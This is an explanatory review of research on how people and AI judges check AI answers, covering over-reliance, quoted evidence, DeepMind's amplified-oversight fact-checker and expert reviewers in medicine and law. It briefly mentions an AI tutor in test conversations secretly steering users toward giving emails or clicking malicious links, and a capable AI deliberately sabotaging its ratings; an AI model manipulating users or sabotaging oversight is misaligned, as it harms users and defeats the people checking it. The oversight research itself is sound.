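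Explanations may also add little when people can work out the answer themselves. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 19 undergraduates could judge whether AI answers to competition maths problems were correct. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the AI's working, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But AI judges that had to respond immediately improved from 55.0% to 84.8% when they saw the working. They couldn't solve the problems that quickly, so the working gave them new information.

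Zhu and colleagues also found that training can make errors harder to catch. They looked at wrong answers to school maths problems that an AI judge had accepted without seeing the working. When AI judges saw working from an early version of one small model, they rejected 72% of these answers. When the working came from the model after further training to produce responses that people prefer, they rejected 60%. The researchers think this training made the working for wrong answers more fluent and convincing. Judges did better when a model compared several of its attempts at a problem and rewrote the working to reflect any disagreements, which gave them new information. Changing only the style didn't help.

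### Checking what an AI says about a video

A video is slower to check than a text, because people can't skim it for a word. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, Møller, Bassignana and colleagues (2026) studied 917 people who answered questions about news and history clips, such as how long the Louvre had been open when the 2025 jewel robbery took place. Unlike the CSIRO researchers, they did not exclude people who never looked at the source.

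Each person went through three rounds, each with three questions and three videos. The videos lasted less than a minute for some people and between one and five minutes for others. Some people had only the videos. The rest could also ask Google's Gemini 3 Flash, an AI model that had processed the videos. For one group, the researchers secretly instructed the AI to give plausible but wrong answers in the last round, and it got more than 90% of its answers wrong.

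People who hadn't watched the relevant part of the video did nearly as well as those who had when the AI was helpful, but their accuracy fell to about 20% when it was wrong. In the videos-only group, which had no AI, people who hadn't watched the relevant part of a long video still answered about half of the questions correctly, using other parts of the video, general knowledge or guesswork.

People who had watched the relevant part of the video did much better, but watching didn't fully protect them from a confident wrong answer. With the wrong AI, their accuracy was 9 percentage points lower than that of the videos-only group for short videos and 5 points lower for long ones. These gaps understate how much asking the AI lowered accuracy, because about half of the answers came from people who had watched the video and never asked it. If those people did as well as the videos-only group,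 accuracy among people who had both watched and asked must have been roughly 19 points lower for short videos and 10 points lower for long ones.

Few people used the videos to check the AI. People who asked the AI about a question usually never watched the part of the video that contained the answer. In the last round, they watched it after asking 13% of the time when the AI was helpful and 20% when it was wrong, which suggests that some wrong answers made people suspicious. The wrong AI also saved people less time than the helpful one, probably because some of them went back to the videos.

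People chose whether to watch, so those who did may have been more careful in general. The sudden change from a reliable AI to one that was almost always wrong is also unusual, and Møller and colleagues point out that the two helpful rounds probably built trust. Because the AI gave so few correct answers in the last round, the results give little evidence of how often suspicious people would have rejected correct ones.

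People rated their confidence at about 4.5 out of 5 on average whether they had no AI, a helpful one or one that gave them wrong answers, so their ratings were almost no use for telling when something had gone wrong.

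## Google DeepMind's tests of evidence for human raters

People who rate answers for AI companies need more help as the answers get harder to check, and AI can provide some of it. Researchers at Google DeepMind use the term *amplified oversight* for using AI to help people judge AI outputs better, even in fields where the AI has more expertise than they do. This is more commonly called scalable oversight, but Jain and colleagues point out that scalable oversight can also mean checking more outputs.

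An AI system can help a rater by criticizing an answer, arguing for and against it, or finding evidence for the rater to read. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues write that giving this help without leading raters to rely on it too much or too little is a problem for psychology, education and the study of how people use computers. These kinds of help are still mostly experimental. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes progress in limited settings but no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production.

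### Training models to quote their sources

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) tried an early version of this idea at OpenAI in *WebGPT*. They trained GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-only web browser. The model could search, follow links and copy passages from web pages, then write an answer that cited those passages. Raters compared pairs of answers to the same question, and a second model learned to predict which answer they would prefer. WebGPT wrote up to 64 answers to a question and kept the one that the second model scored highest.

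The passages spared raters from researching each subject themselves. Nakano and colleagues argue that judging whether a passage supports a claim is much easier than judging whether the claim is true. They also argue that it is easier to write clear instructions for this task, so different raters should agree more often.

They also warned of two risks. Raters reward references they find convincing, so a model can learn to choose passages that favour its answer and leave out the rest. Citations also make answers look more authoritative, so users could rely on them too much. WebGPT sometimes quoted very unreliable sources. For example, when someone asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish leads to success, it answered that a wish can come true "by the power of thought".

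*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) presents DeepMind's GopherCite, which made the raters' job even easier. Each answer came with a quotation, and the software let the model quote only words that appeared in the source. Raters didn't have to search a whole page or wonder whether the model had made up the quotation. They judged whether the answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was enough to convince them it was true. For one set of factual questions, 80% of the answers passed both tests.

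But an answer can pass both tests and still be false. On questions designed to attract common misconceptions, raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22.4% were true. One question was what drinking Red Bull gives you, and GopherCite answered "wings", quoting a page about the company's slogan. A true answer would have been hard to support, because few web pages mention that the drink doesn't make people grow wings.

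Menick and colleagues also worried about cherry-picked quotations, such as one from a study whose results other researchers had failed to reproduce. They suggested having a second AI look for quotations against the answer.

### An AI checker for Gemini's answers

Jain and colleagues, including Vladimir Mikulik, one of GopherCite's developers, continued this work. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini had given to real users' questions in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence, and the researchers treated the majority's verdict as correct.

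They then trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model far weaker than those of late 2026, to check the sentences. Given a sentence about strawberries being a good source of vitamin C, for example, the checker works through five steps:

1. It splits the sentence into claims: strawberries contain vitamin C, and the amount is a large part of what people need each day.
2. It searches the web for evidence on each claim.
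3. It selects exact quotations, such as one that gives an adult's daily requirement as 40 mg and another that gives the content of 100 grams of strawberries as 58.8 mg.
4. It explains what the quotations imply about each claim and gives a verdict on it.
5. It gives a verdict on the whole sentence, which counts as accurate only if every claim in it is.

The researchers ran the checker 50 times on each sentence, discarded any outputs with formatting errors, and used the most common verdict. They measured the checker's confidence as the share of the remaining outputs that agreed with this verdict.

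The checker judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. Raters from an online platform, who could search the web but had no help from the checker, judged 75.1% correctly. But the raters did better than the checker on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower. The majority verdict of several raters was right for about 71% of these sentences, compared with 60.5% for the checker. When the researchers used the raters' verdicts for these sentences and the checker's for the rest, overall accuracy rose to 89.3%.

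Jain and colleagues expect AI checkers to keep improving, but they give reasons to keep people involved. For example, a very capable AI might deliberately sabotage its ratings, and people's values change in ways an AI can't learn without asking them.

### Nine kinds of help

In a second wave of experiments, the researchers tested whether the checker could help raters with the cases it found hard itself. They divided a pool of raters into ten separate groups, with an average of 72 people taking part in each. One group had no help. The others saw different parts of the checker's output:

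- search results alone, with links and short snippets
- search results and the quotations the checker had selected as evidence
- evidence and reasoning
- evidence, reasoning and the checker's confidence
- the verdict alone
- the verdict and the checker's confidence
- evidence, reasoning and verdicts
- evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence
- two opposed outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate

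Search results with quoted evidence were the only form of help that significantly improved raters' accuracy on the 280 hard cases relative to no help. The table compares raters who saw this evidence with unassisted raters and with those who also saw the reasoning and verdicts.

| What raters saw | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong | Accuracy overall | Sensitivity (d′) | Response bias (c) |
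| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Jain and colleagues don't report the 45%, but it follows from the other accuracy figures in that row and the checker's own accuracy. The last two columns apply the signal detection formulas to the checker's verdicts. They count a rater's disagreement with a wrong verdict as a caught error, even if the rater never saw the verdict. These columns don't show how often raters caught inaccurate sentences.

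The evidence helped raters when the AI was right and did not detectably hurt them when it was wrong. The increase from 61.5% to 64.0% was not statistically significant, and a study of this size could also miss a loss of a few percentage points. Still, the evidence seems to have improved checking, mainly in sensitivity.

Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdicts improved even more when the AI was right, but did much worse than raters with no help when it was wrong. They agreed with the AI more often in both cases, so the main change was in response bias. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) reports the same effect in CSIRO's experiment, where AI explanations made people miss more errors.

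Quoted evidence can be useful even when the checker misjudges it. Suppose the checker examines the false sentence about small muscles pulling the heart's valves open. It finds a textbook passage that says these muscles keep the valves from turning inside out, but labels the sentence "accurate" because the passage mentions both the muscles and the valves. A rater who sees only the quotation has a good chance of noticing the conflict, but has less reason to look for it if the label is shown too.

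The experiment doesn't clearly show which part of the AI's output caused the over-reliance. When the AI was wrong, raters were less accurate if they saw its verdict with evidence and reasoning, or with only a confidence score. Seeing the verdict alone, or the reasoning without a verdict, also lowered their accuracy, but not significantly.

Warren and colleagues found that explanations didn't increase over-reliance when people could easily open the evidence, which seems to contradict this result. But everyone in their experiment saw the AI's verdict, so they were testing the effect of adding reasons to it, while Jain and colleagues compared showing both verdicts and reasons with giving no AI help. Both results could be right if the verdict causes most of the over-reliance. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which covers the same experiment as Warren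 and colleagues, adds that people who said they relied more on the AI used the explanations more, while those who relied on it less used the evidence more.

### Opposed arguments, bonuses and time

The two opposed outputs were a simple form of debate, which Nakano and colleagues and Menick and colleagues had both suggested as a remedy for one-sided evidence. The opposed outputs didn't cause over-reliance, but they didn't help either. Raters who saw them were right 64.9% of the time, the lowest average of any group, though not significantly lower than the unassisted raters' average.

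This was a weak test of debate. The researchers hadn't trained the checker to argue for both sides, and raters had twice as much text to read as in any other group. They may have ignored it. Search results alone also made little difference, so the checker seems to have helped most by picking out the relevant quotations.

The evidence for this is only moderate. The improvement from quoted evidence had a p-value of .023, but it was one of nine comparisons with the unassisted group and would not be significant after a strict correction for multiple tests. Of the other kinds of help, quoted evidence did significantly better than only opposed arguments and verdicts with confidence.

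Evidence helped less when raters could earn a bonus. The researchers offered some groups double pay if at least 80% of their ratings were correct. In these groups, accuracy was 72.4% with evidence and 68.9% without help, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The bonus also didn't reduce over-reliance on verdicts and reasoning, although more money had reduced it in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues. Checking a fact may take knowledge or search skills that a bonus can't supply, whereas checking a maze route takes only attention.

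All nine kinds of help made raters slower, so some of the benefit of the evidence may have come from raters spending more time on each sentence. In the CSIRO experiment, retrieved passages saved time, probably because participants without help had to look through a whole article, while DeepMind's unaided raters could decide how long to search the web.

### How the combined accuracy reached 91.3%

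The second wave produced too few ratings per sentence for a reliable majority verdict, so the researchers ran the evidence version again and let everyone from the earlier experiments take part. The majority verdict of the 264 people who did was right for 84.5% of the hard cases. Combining these verdicts with the checker's verdicts on the other sentences raised overall accuracy from 87.7% for the AI alone to 91.3%. This meant about 69 fewer mistakes in 1,918 sentences, a cut of almost 30%.

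This result is impressive because people usually struggle to improve on an AI that is better than they are. But it doesn't show how much the evidence contributed. The combination with unassisted raters had reached 89.3%, using ratings from the first wave, before many of the raters had practised. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may explain part of the difference. They also chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, so the combination might do slightly worse on new ones.

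### Practised raters gained nothing from the evidence

A third wave, with an average of 471 people in each of four groups, drew on the same pool of raters. Without help, raters now judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1% in the first wave. They were right on 74.1% of the hard cases, slightly more than second-wave raters who had seen the evidence.

Quoted evidence no longer made a significant difference. Raters who saw the checker's full output, including its verdicts and confidence, did significantly worse than unassisted raters on the hard cases (70.0% versus 74.1%). Combining people and AI was still more accurate overall than the AI alone (87.7%), with accuracy of 90.3% with unassisted raters, 90.5% with evidence and 88.9% with the full output.

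This looks like the expertise reversal effect, which researchers usually attribute to experienced people having to process extra information they don't need. That could apply here if practised raters had learned to find good sources themselves, making the checker's quotations redundant.

A simpler explanation for the harm from verdicts is that raters lose more by deferring to the AI checker as they improve. Suppose raters replace their own answer with the checker's in 30% of the hard cases, chosen at random. The checker is right in 60.5% of these cases. Second-wave raters, who were right 67.3% of the time without help, would lose about two percentage points. Practised raters, at 74.1%, would lose about four, which is the size of the drop in the third wave. In the second wave, the benefit of the quotations could easily have hidden the smaller loss. This explanation doesn't require the full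 output to overload raters' working memory, and the researchers didn't measure mental effort.

The raters' expertise also differed from that of the more knowledgeable students in Mayer's experiments, who knew about machines. The raters had practised checking facts on many subjects, which can make someone better at finding reliable websites without teaching them about a particular subject, such as heart valves.

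It's also unclear how much of the improvement came from practice. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to practise, so some of the improvement may have come from weaker raters leaving. Some raters may also have seen the same sentences in an earlier wave, or learned from the checker's evidence what good evidence looks like. If the evidence taught them to check better, the disappearance of its benefit would be a sign that it had worked. To test this, researchers could train one random group with evidence and another without it, then test both without help.

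### A smaller gain on more varied tasks

Rishub Jain, one of the DeepMind study's two lead authors, later directed a project that tested whether its results extend beyond fact-checking. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,886 questions from nine sources for the project's paper, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. The set included difficult science questions, logic puzzles, questions about long stories, and conversations in which people had to decide whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously.

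More than 420 people answered the questions without the researchers' AI assistance, though they could search the internet. On the 952 questions in the main test, their majority verdict was right 49.9% of the time, compared with 68.9% for GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. The best way of combining the human and model answers was right 69.3% of the time, but the study was far too small to tell whether this gain of 0.4 percentage points over the model alone was real.

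One reason is that there was little to gain, since the AI was wrong and the people were right on only 8.9% of the questions. The other is that the AI's confidence was a poor guide to which questions these were. For the conversations with suspicious assistants, it was no better than chance at separating the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. DeepMind's method depends on sending people the cases where the AI is likely to be wrong, so it can't work well when the AI is just as confident in its mistakes as in its right answers.

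In one set of conversations, an AI tutor secretly tried to manipulate its user. People were better than the AI rater at noticing when the tutor steered the conversation towards getting someone's email address, but worse at noticing suspicious links. Giving each kind of case to whichever rater handles it better might work where assigning cases by confidence fails.

Xu and colleagues also tested two kinds of assistance on questions for which the AI had low confidence. In the first, 46 people saw the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Their accuracy was 38.3%, compared with 28.4% for people without help and 37.7% for the AI. Accuracy clearly improved only on questions that the AI had answered correctly, where it rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. Where the AI was wrong, it rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could be due to chance. People weren't very good at telling right suggestions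 from wrong ones, adopting the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong.

In the second kind, the AI split each question into smaller ones and asked people for help with those it was unsure about. This seemed to help with questions that required looking up several facts, but it failed on every suspicious conversation. In one, an assistant gave gardening advice while trying to get the user to click a malicious link. The AI split the conversation into ten questions about gardening and none about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously, so a rater who carefully checked all ten answers would still have missed the problem.

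Xu and colleagues therefore provide more evidence that people over-rely on an AI's answers, but they don't test DeepMind's most promising kind of help, which is quoted evidence without the AI's conclusions. They also note that all their participants were lay raters, and that experts might do much better on the science questions.

Neither study shows whether pictures help raters. The DeepMind experiments used written quotations and search results as evidence, and Xu and colleagues removed questions with image links from their set. A diagram without a verdict can leave out the fact that the rater needs, as the heart diagram does for the false sentence about the valves, so it may not be the visual equivalent of a quotation.

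## Expert reviewers: researchers, doctors and lawyers

A cardiologist could reject the sentence about small muscles pulling the heart's valves open without looking at a diagram or a source. Most participants in the experiments on learning and checking had no such knowledge, so the results may not apply to professionals. There are four reasons to expect a difference:

- Experts already have the mental model that a diagram gives a beginner.
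- They look for omissions and misused sources, which a link to one passage can hide.
- In fields such as radiology, the picture is the evidence and not an aid to understanding.
- The errors they have to find may be rare, which makes them easier to miss.

### Experts who already have the mental model

In Mayer's experiments, students who knew about machines gained little from pictures. An aid can even make knowledgeable people do worse, which is called the expertise reversal effect. Kalyuga (2007) explains in *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction* that experts who get an explanation of something they know still have to read it, match it with their own knowledge and reconcile any differences. This uses working memory that they need for the harder parts of the task. Beginners lack that knowledge, so the same explanation saves them from trial and error.

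Kalyuga, Paul Chandler and John Sweller demonstrated the effect in 1998 with trainees learning about electrical wiring diagrams. One version of the material had explanations printed inside the diagrams, and the other had the diagrams alone. At first, trainees with the explanations did better, by 1.67 standard deviations on a test of operation and troubleshooting and by 1.89 on a test of finding faults. After intensive training, they did worse by 0.44 and 0.88 standard deviations, and trainees with the diagrams alone found the material easier.

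Of these tasks, finding faults is the most like checking an answer, and the explanations did more harm there. But the faults were in circuits, and the explanations were correct. Only the text became redundant, so an engineer checking an AI answer might do better with a good diagram and less prose.

The effect of placement can also reverse with expertise. Kalyuga describes experiments by Yeung and colleagues in which readers got definitions of difficult words either directly above the words or in a glossary at the end. Fifth-graders understood the text somewhat better with the definitions above the words (d = 0.30), while university students did better with the glossary (d = 0.53). So a layout that puts a source beside every claim may suit beginners better than experts.

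A 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod combined 176 effect sizes from 60 studies. According to Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All*, beginners learned more with a lot of support than with little (d = 0.505), while people who already knew a lot learned less (d = −0.428). If scores follow a bell curve, the average beginner with a lot of support did better than about 69% of beginners with little support. The average knowledgeable person with a lot of support did better than only about 33% of knowledgeable people with little. The effect was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities.

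This is good evidence that the effect exists in teaching, but "expert" has an unusual meaning here. Kalyuga uses it for anyone who can fluently do one narrow kind of task, so a preschool child could be an expert at folding paper. The trainees in the wiring experiments became "experts" within weeks. We therefore can't tell directly from this research how a doctor with 20 years' experience would use a diagram.

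Experts may also need help when the material is hard even for them. Kalyuga describes a study of a gas simulation in which pupils who knew more science learned less when the screen added icons, such as a burner to represent temperature. This happened only when pupils had to think about two quantities at a time, and the icons helped everyone when there were three.

Professionals can also know their field well without knowing the case in front of them. Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026), in *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, point out that doctors reading about an unfamiliar patient may struggle to tell a rare but true detail from an AI error. A cardiologist knows how valves work, but needs the record to check whether this patient had one replaced in 2019.

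Wrong advice can mislead experts even when they have the relevant knowledge. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan. Physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. For half of the physicians, the advice on three of the cases contained deliberate errors. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the 44 participants consulted the advice, and that those who got the flawed version scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

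The other physicians also got advice, but it was unaltered, so part of the gap may exist because good advice helped them. Still, medical knowledge and AI training together did not fully offset the effect of the errors.

### Researchers checking answers for their own work

Experiments with planted errors can't show when professionals would choose to check AI answers. For *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 researchers use AI tools for 30 minutes each on tasks they had already planned for their own work. They didn't tell the participants beforehand that the study was about checking. Most participants used GPT-4o.

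Eleven of the 16 were doctoral students, and ten had worked on their topic for a year or less. They were trained in research, but many were still learning their subject.

Participants often checked what the AI wrote when it conflicted with something they knew. Two became suspicious when the AI seemed to credit a claim to the wrong source, and one of them also noticed that it had merged two items from a list in the paper. Another doubted a summary because its wording didn't sound like the paper's authors. Only someone who knows a source can notice such things, which may be why participants checked parts of summaries of papers they knew but often accepted summaries of unfamiliar papers without checking. One participant said of an unfamiliar term, "I have never heard of this. So this is, I guess, useful".

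Six participants pointed out inaccuracies but carried on without checking them. One saw that the AI had written "GPT-4" where the paper was about GPT-4V, a different version, and decided it didn't matter. That was probably a sensible use of time, since the same participant did check a point central to the task. Six people also put off checking until they needed the information for their own writing. Visani Scozzi and colleagues warn that this need may never arise.

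When participants did check, they usually opened the source and looked for the claim. This could take a lot of work. One person searched a paper for "mind perception theory" and found the passage only after deleting the word "theory". Other people's searches failed because the AI had reworded the idea. A link to the exact passage would have saved them this work.

Other checks failed for reasons that such a link wouldn't fix. One participant asked for sources three times and got made-up references in a convincing academic style, along with the same two partly relevant links. Another asked for papers about storytelling, and the answer began by repeating that request. The participant later reread the conversation to find out what had gone wrong and realized that the AI had never suggested any. The same person rejected a paper because a research tool had wrongly labelled it a systematic review.

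The study doesn't show how many errors participants missed, because nobody checked all the answers independently. Thinking aloud also reveals little about quick decisions not to check, as Visani Scozzi and colleagues acknowledge.

### Sources that support only part of the story

People who know a subject well notice other problems. For *Search Engines in the AI Era* (2025), Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues asked 21 people to put technical questions from their own fields to both Google and an AI search tool (Perplexity, Bing Copilot or YouChat). The participants included doctoral students, researchers and people working in industry, with expertise in areas such as medicine, transport and AI.

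All 21 participants complained about citations that didn't support the statements beside them. One participant knew that a statement was true but couldn't find it in the source. An expert can accept such a statement from memory, but a beginner who checks the source carefully might reject it.

Nineteen experts complained that the tools picked only the parts of a source that suited the question. One opened a page that gave arguments for and against a proposal and saw that the answer used only one side. A link to the exact passage can hide this problem, because the passage supports the sentence. The reader has to look at the rest of the page to see what is missing.

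A long list of sources can also look like independent support when it isn't. One Perplexity answer came with eight sources, many of which had the same content. Twelve participants complained about such duplicates.

These numbers show how many people raised each complaint, not how often the tools made each mistake. The tools have also changed since then. But selective quotation is possible even when every citation is accurate, so better citations alone won't eliminate it.

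Participants clicked on about one source per question with the AI tools and 3.8 with Google, which isn't surprising, since search results give little information until opened. A comparison within the AI tools is more revealing. The researchers asked participants for their opinions on topics such as zoos, then had them enter questions that leaned one way or the other, such as "Why should zoos exist?" Participants opened an average of 0.48 sources when the question leaned towards their own view and 1.72 when it leaned against it.

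These were debate questions, not ones about the participants' own fields. But the same habit would be a problem for any reviewer with strong views. A professional who believes in a treatment may accept an overstated claim in its favour and spend the time checking claims against it.

Lawyers should be a good test of linked citations because they routinely rely on the exact words of a source. However, there seem to be no controlled experiments on how well practising lawyers catch errors in AI research tools with such links. The closest evidence here comes from one doctoral student in law, among the 16 researchers Visani Scozzi and colleagues observed. The student planned to check information before using it in written work, and came across at least one broken link. The student also treated agreement between ChatGPT and Gemini as support for an answer, although two AI models can make the same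 mistake.

Selective quotation is especially risky with legal sources. An AI answer can quote a judgment exactly, with a working link, and still be wrong about the law. The quoted sentence may be one side's argument, which the judge later rejected, or a higher court may have overturned the decision. An experienced lawyer would know to look for both problems, but only an experiment could show whether they would do so under time pressure.

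### What links to patient records leave out

Some medical software now links each sentence of an AI summary to the patient's record. Parambath and colleagues tested such a system with 46 clinicians, including medical students. Clicking a sentence opened the original note beside the summary and highlighted the note's most similar sentence. The clinicians gave the system an average of 86 out of 100 on a standard usability scale and liked being able to check important or unexpected statements without interrupting their reading.

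The study used invented patient records and came partly from Abstractive Health, a company in this business. It didn't measure whether the links helped clinicians find mistakes.

A link like this should help reviewers catch some errors. In one example from *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026), a cardiology note described the narrowing of a patient's heart valve as severe, but the AI summary called it moderate. A doctor who clicked on that sentence in the summary and saw the original note would probably notice the difference. But the link would not have helped if the summary had left out the valve problem, because there would have been no sentence to click.

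Kahl and colleagues collected written comments from ten physicians on 147 AI summaries of real records. The physicians reported missing information 46 times and false information five times. One summary left out a patient's assessment for a kidney transplant, although the AI had been given a note that mentioned it. Kahl and colleagues consider missing information harder to detect than false information. The Hospitalist quotes Topaz as saying that omissions in AI-written medical notes are "harder to spot than fabrications because the surrounding note still reads coherently".

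These physicians noticed nine times as many omissions as false statements, which could also count against this worry. In *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology* (2026), clinicians likewise found that 45% of AI summaries weren't thorough, and they had to correct errors in 40%. Experts can notice omissions when asked to evaluate a summary.

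However, nobody knows how many errors the doctors missed. If a summary contains ten omissions for every false statement, and doctors catch half of the omissions and nearly all of the false statements, they will still report about five times as many omissions as false statements. The physicians in the study by Kahl and colleagues were also testing the software before its release, which gave them more reason to look for gaps than they would have on a busy ward.

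Some of the omissions also occurred because the software used a March 2023 version of GPT-4 that could handle only a few notes at a time. Newer models can process far more of a record at once, though they still have to select what to leave out.

In ordinary use, doctors may rarely check an AI summary against the record. Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, had eight physicians answer 19 questions about each of eight heart failure patients. For some patients they had only the record, and for others they also had an AI summary with references to the notes. When they had a summary, they relied on it alone for 69.5% of the questions.

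| | Record only | Record and AI summary | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions answered correctly | 88.1% | 86.7% | .42 |
| Time per patient | 10.3 minutes | 9.5 minutes | .46 |

The physicians praised the references for letting them verify the summaries, yet they answered most questions without leaving the summary. That was reasonable here, since their answers were about as accurate either way, but it made their accuracy depend heavily on that of the summaries. Verma and colleagues planted no errors, so the study can't show whether the physicians would have noticed a bad summary. The references were at the bottom, and some physicians asked to see them by hovering over the text instead.

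Researchers could test whether links make omissions harder to notice by removing an important fact from some summaries and adding a false statement to others. They could then compare how many omissions and false statements doctors catch with and without links. If links draw attention to what the summary says, doctors with links might catch more false statements but fewer omissions.

### When the picture is the evidence

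In Mayer's experiments, a picture helped students understand a correct explanation. A radiologist, however, uses the scan as evidence to check the AI's finding, so omitting it to spare an expert redundant information would make no sense.

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, tested whether wrong AI suggestions mislead radiologists, who can see the evidence for themselves. Nine radiologists each read the same 20 brain scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with marks from commercial AI software and once without. In ten of the scans, the software had marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel) where there was only a normal feature such as a loop.

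*Automation Bias in Mammography*, an older experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, gave radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion*, 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked on the standard BI-RADS scale. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

The table shows the results of both experiments by level of experience. The aneurysm columns give the share of ratings in which radiologists were certain there was no aneurysm where the AI had wrongly marked one.

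| Experience | Certain of no aneurysm, without AI | Certain of no aneurysm, with the false mark | Mammogram rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammogram rated correctly, wrong suggestion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Least | 63% | 23% | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 60% | 47% | 81% | 25% |
| Most | 63% | 63% | 82% | 46% |

False aneurysm marks strongly affected the beginners, who also recommended follow-up MRI scans 21 times instead of nine. The most experienced radiologists showed no such effect, and they read the scans faster with the AI (118 seconds instead of 154). But in the mammography experiment, wrong suggestions misled even the most experienced radiologists more than half the time.

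Experience therefore helps, but how much seems to depend on what the AI shows. An expert can inspect the spot marked as an aneurysm and dismiss the mark, whereas a suggested rating covers the whole image without showing what it is based on. DeepMind's raters likewise did better with quoted evidence than with verdicts.

The experiments also differ in ways that could explain the gap. The mammography figures compare wrong suggestions with right ones. The right suggestions probably helped, so the figures overstate how much harm a wrong suggestion does compared with no suggestion. The aneurysm experiment had only three radiologists at each level, too few to rule out a modest effect on experts. The review *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that wrong advice also influenced experts reading chest X-rays.

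An AI's missed finding may be more dangerous than a false one. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which the AI wrongly indicated that some mammograms showed no cancer. The median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% to 39%. Eye tracking showed that they fixated on the cancers less often and for less time. The AI's output gave them less reason to examine the evidence on the screen.

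So classroom findings can apply to radiologists even though they have the evidence in view. An AI mark on a scan works like the arrows and highlights that Mayer calls signaling, and it seems to direct an expert's attention just as those cues direct a student's.

Experts may also act on a finding they don't believe. Two radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons, even if they doubted it. A better display of the evidence wouldn't change that decision, because they would already have judged the scan correctly.

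### Errors that are rare

In visual search studies, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. After many searches that turn up nothing, they become more willing to conclude that there is nothing to find, and they may also stop looking sooner.

Signal detection theory shows how large this effect could be even for a checker who never gets tired. Suppose a checker has the same sensitivity as Carla had when she read the source passages (2.1) and tries to make as few mistakes as possible, counting missed errors and false rejections equally. If 30 of 100 answers are wrong, the best cut-off catches about three quarters of the errors. If only two of 100 are wrong, the best cut-off catches just over a fifth, even though the checker's sensitivity is the same.

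If missing an error is 49 times as bad as rejecting a correct answer, as it may be in medicine, the same checker should catch about 85% of errors even when only two answers in 100 are wrong. The checker would also reject about 14 correct answers in every 100 reviewed, which a reviewer may find hard to keep up for weeks.

The studies of professionals offer little evidence on whether people catch rare errors, because the AI in them was often wrong. It was wrong on 12 of the 40 mammograms after the opening run, half of the aneurysm scans, and half of the written cases for the physicians in Pakistan who got flawed advice. Only about 2% of people in the general population have a brain aneurysm.

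At that rate, an AI system would miss an aneurysm much less often than it would mark one that isn't there. Suppose it finds 90% of aneurysms and wrongly marks 10% of scans without one. Among 1,000 people, 20 have an aneurysm. The AI finds 18 of these, misses two, and wrongly marks the scans of 98 people who don't have one. Radiologists would therefore get plenty of practice at rejecting false marks, but would see a missed aneurysm only once in 500 scans.

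The aneurysm experiment tested only false marks, the common kind of error, because the researchers chose scans with either a correct mark or a false one. The radiologists showed little concern about aneurysms the AI might miss, and many assumed its makers had designed it to miss as few as possible.

Some professionals still see AI errors often. The breast surgery clinicians had to correct 40% of their AI summaries, and every expert who tried the AI search tools found misused citations. People who see errors that often have good reason to stay alert. But those systems used older models, and errors will become rarer as AI systems improve.

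Reviewers can quickly become less careful after seeing a run of correct answers. Visani Scozzi and colleagues watched one researcher look up a quotation in a summary because an AI had previously given them inaccurate ones. The quotation was real, and the researcher accepted the next two without checking. By contrast, according to comments that Kim, Schramm and colleagues collected, very experienced radiologists who find one aneurysm tend to search more carefully for another.
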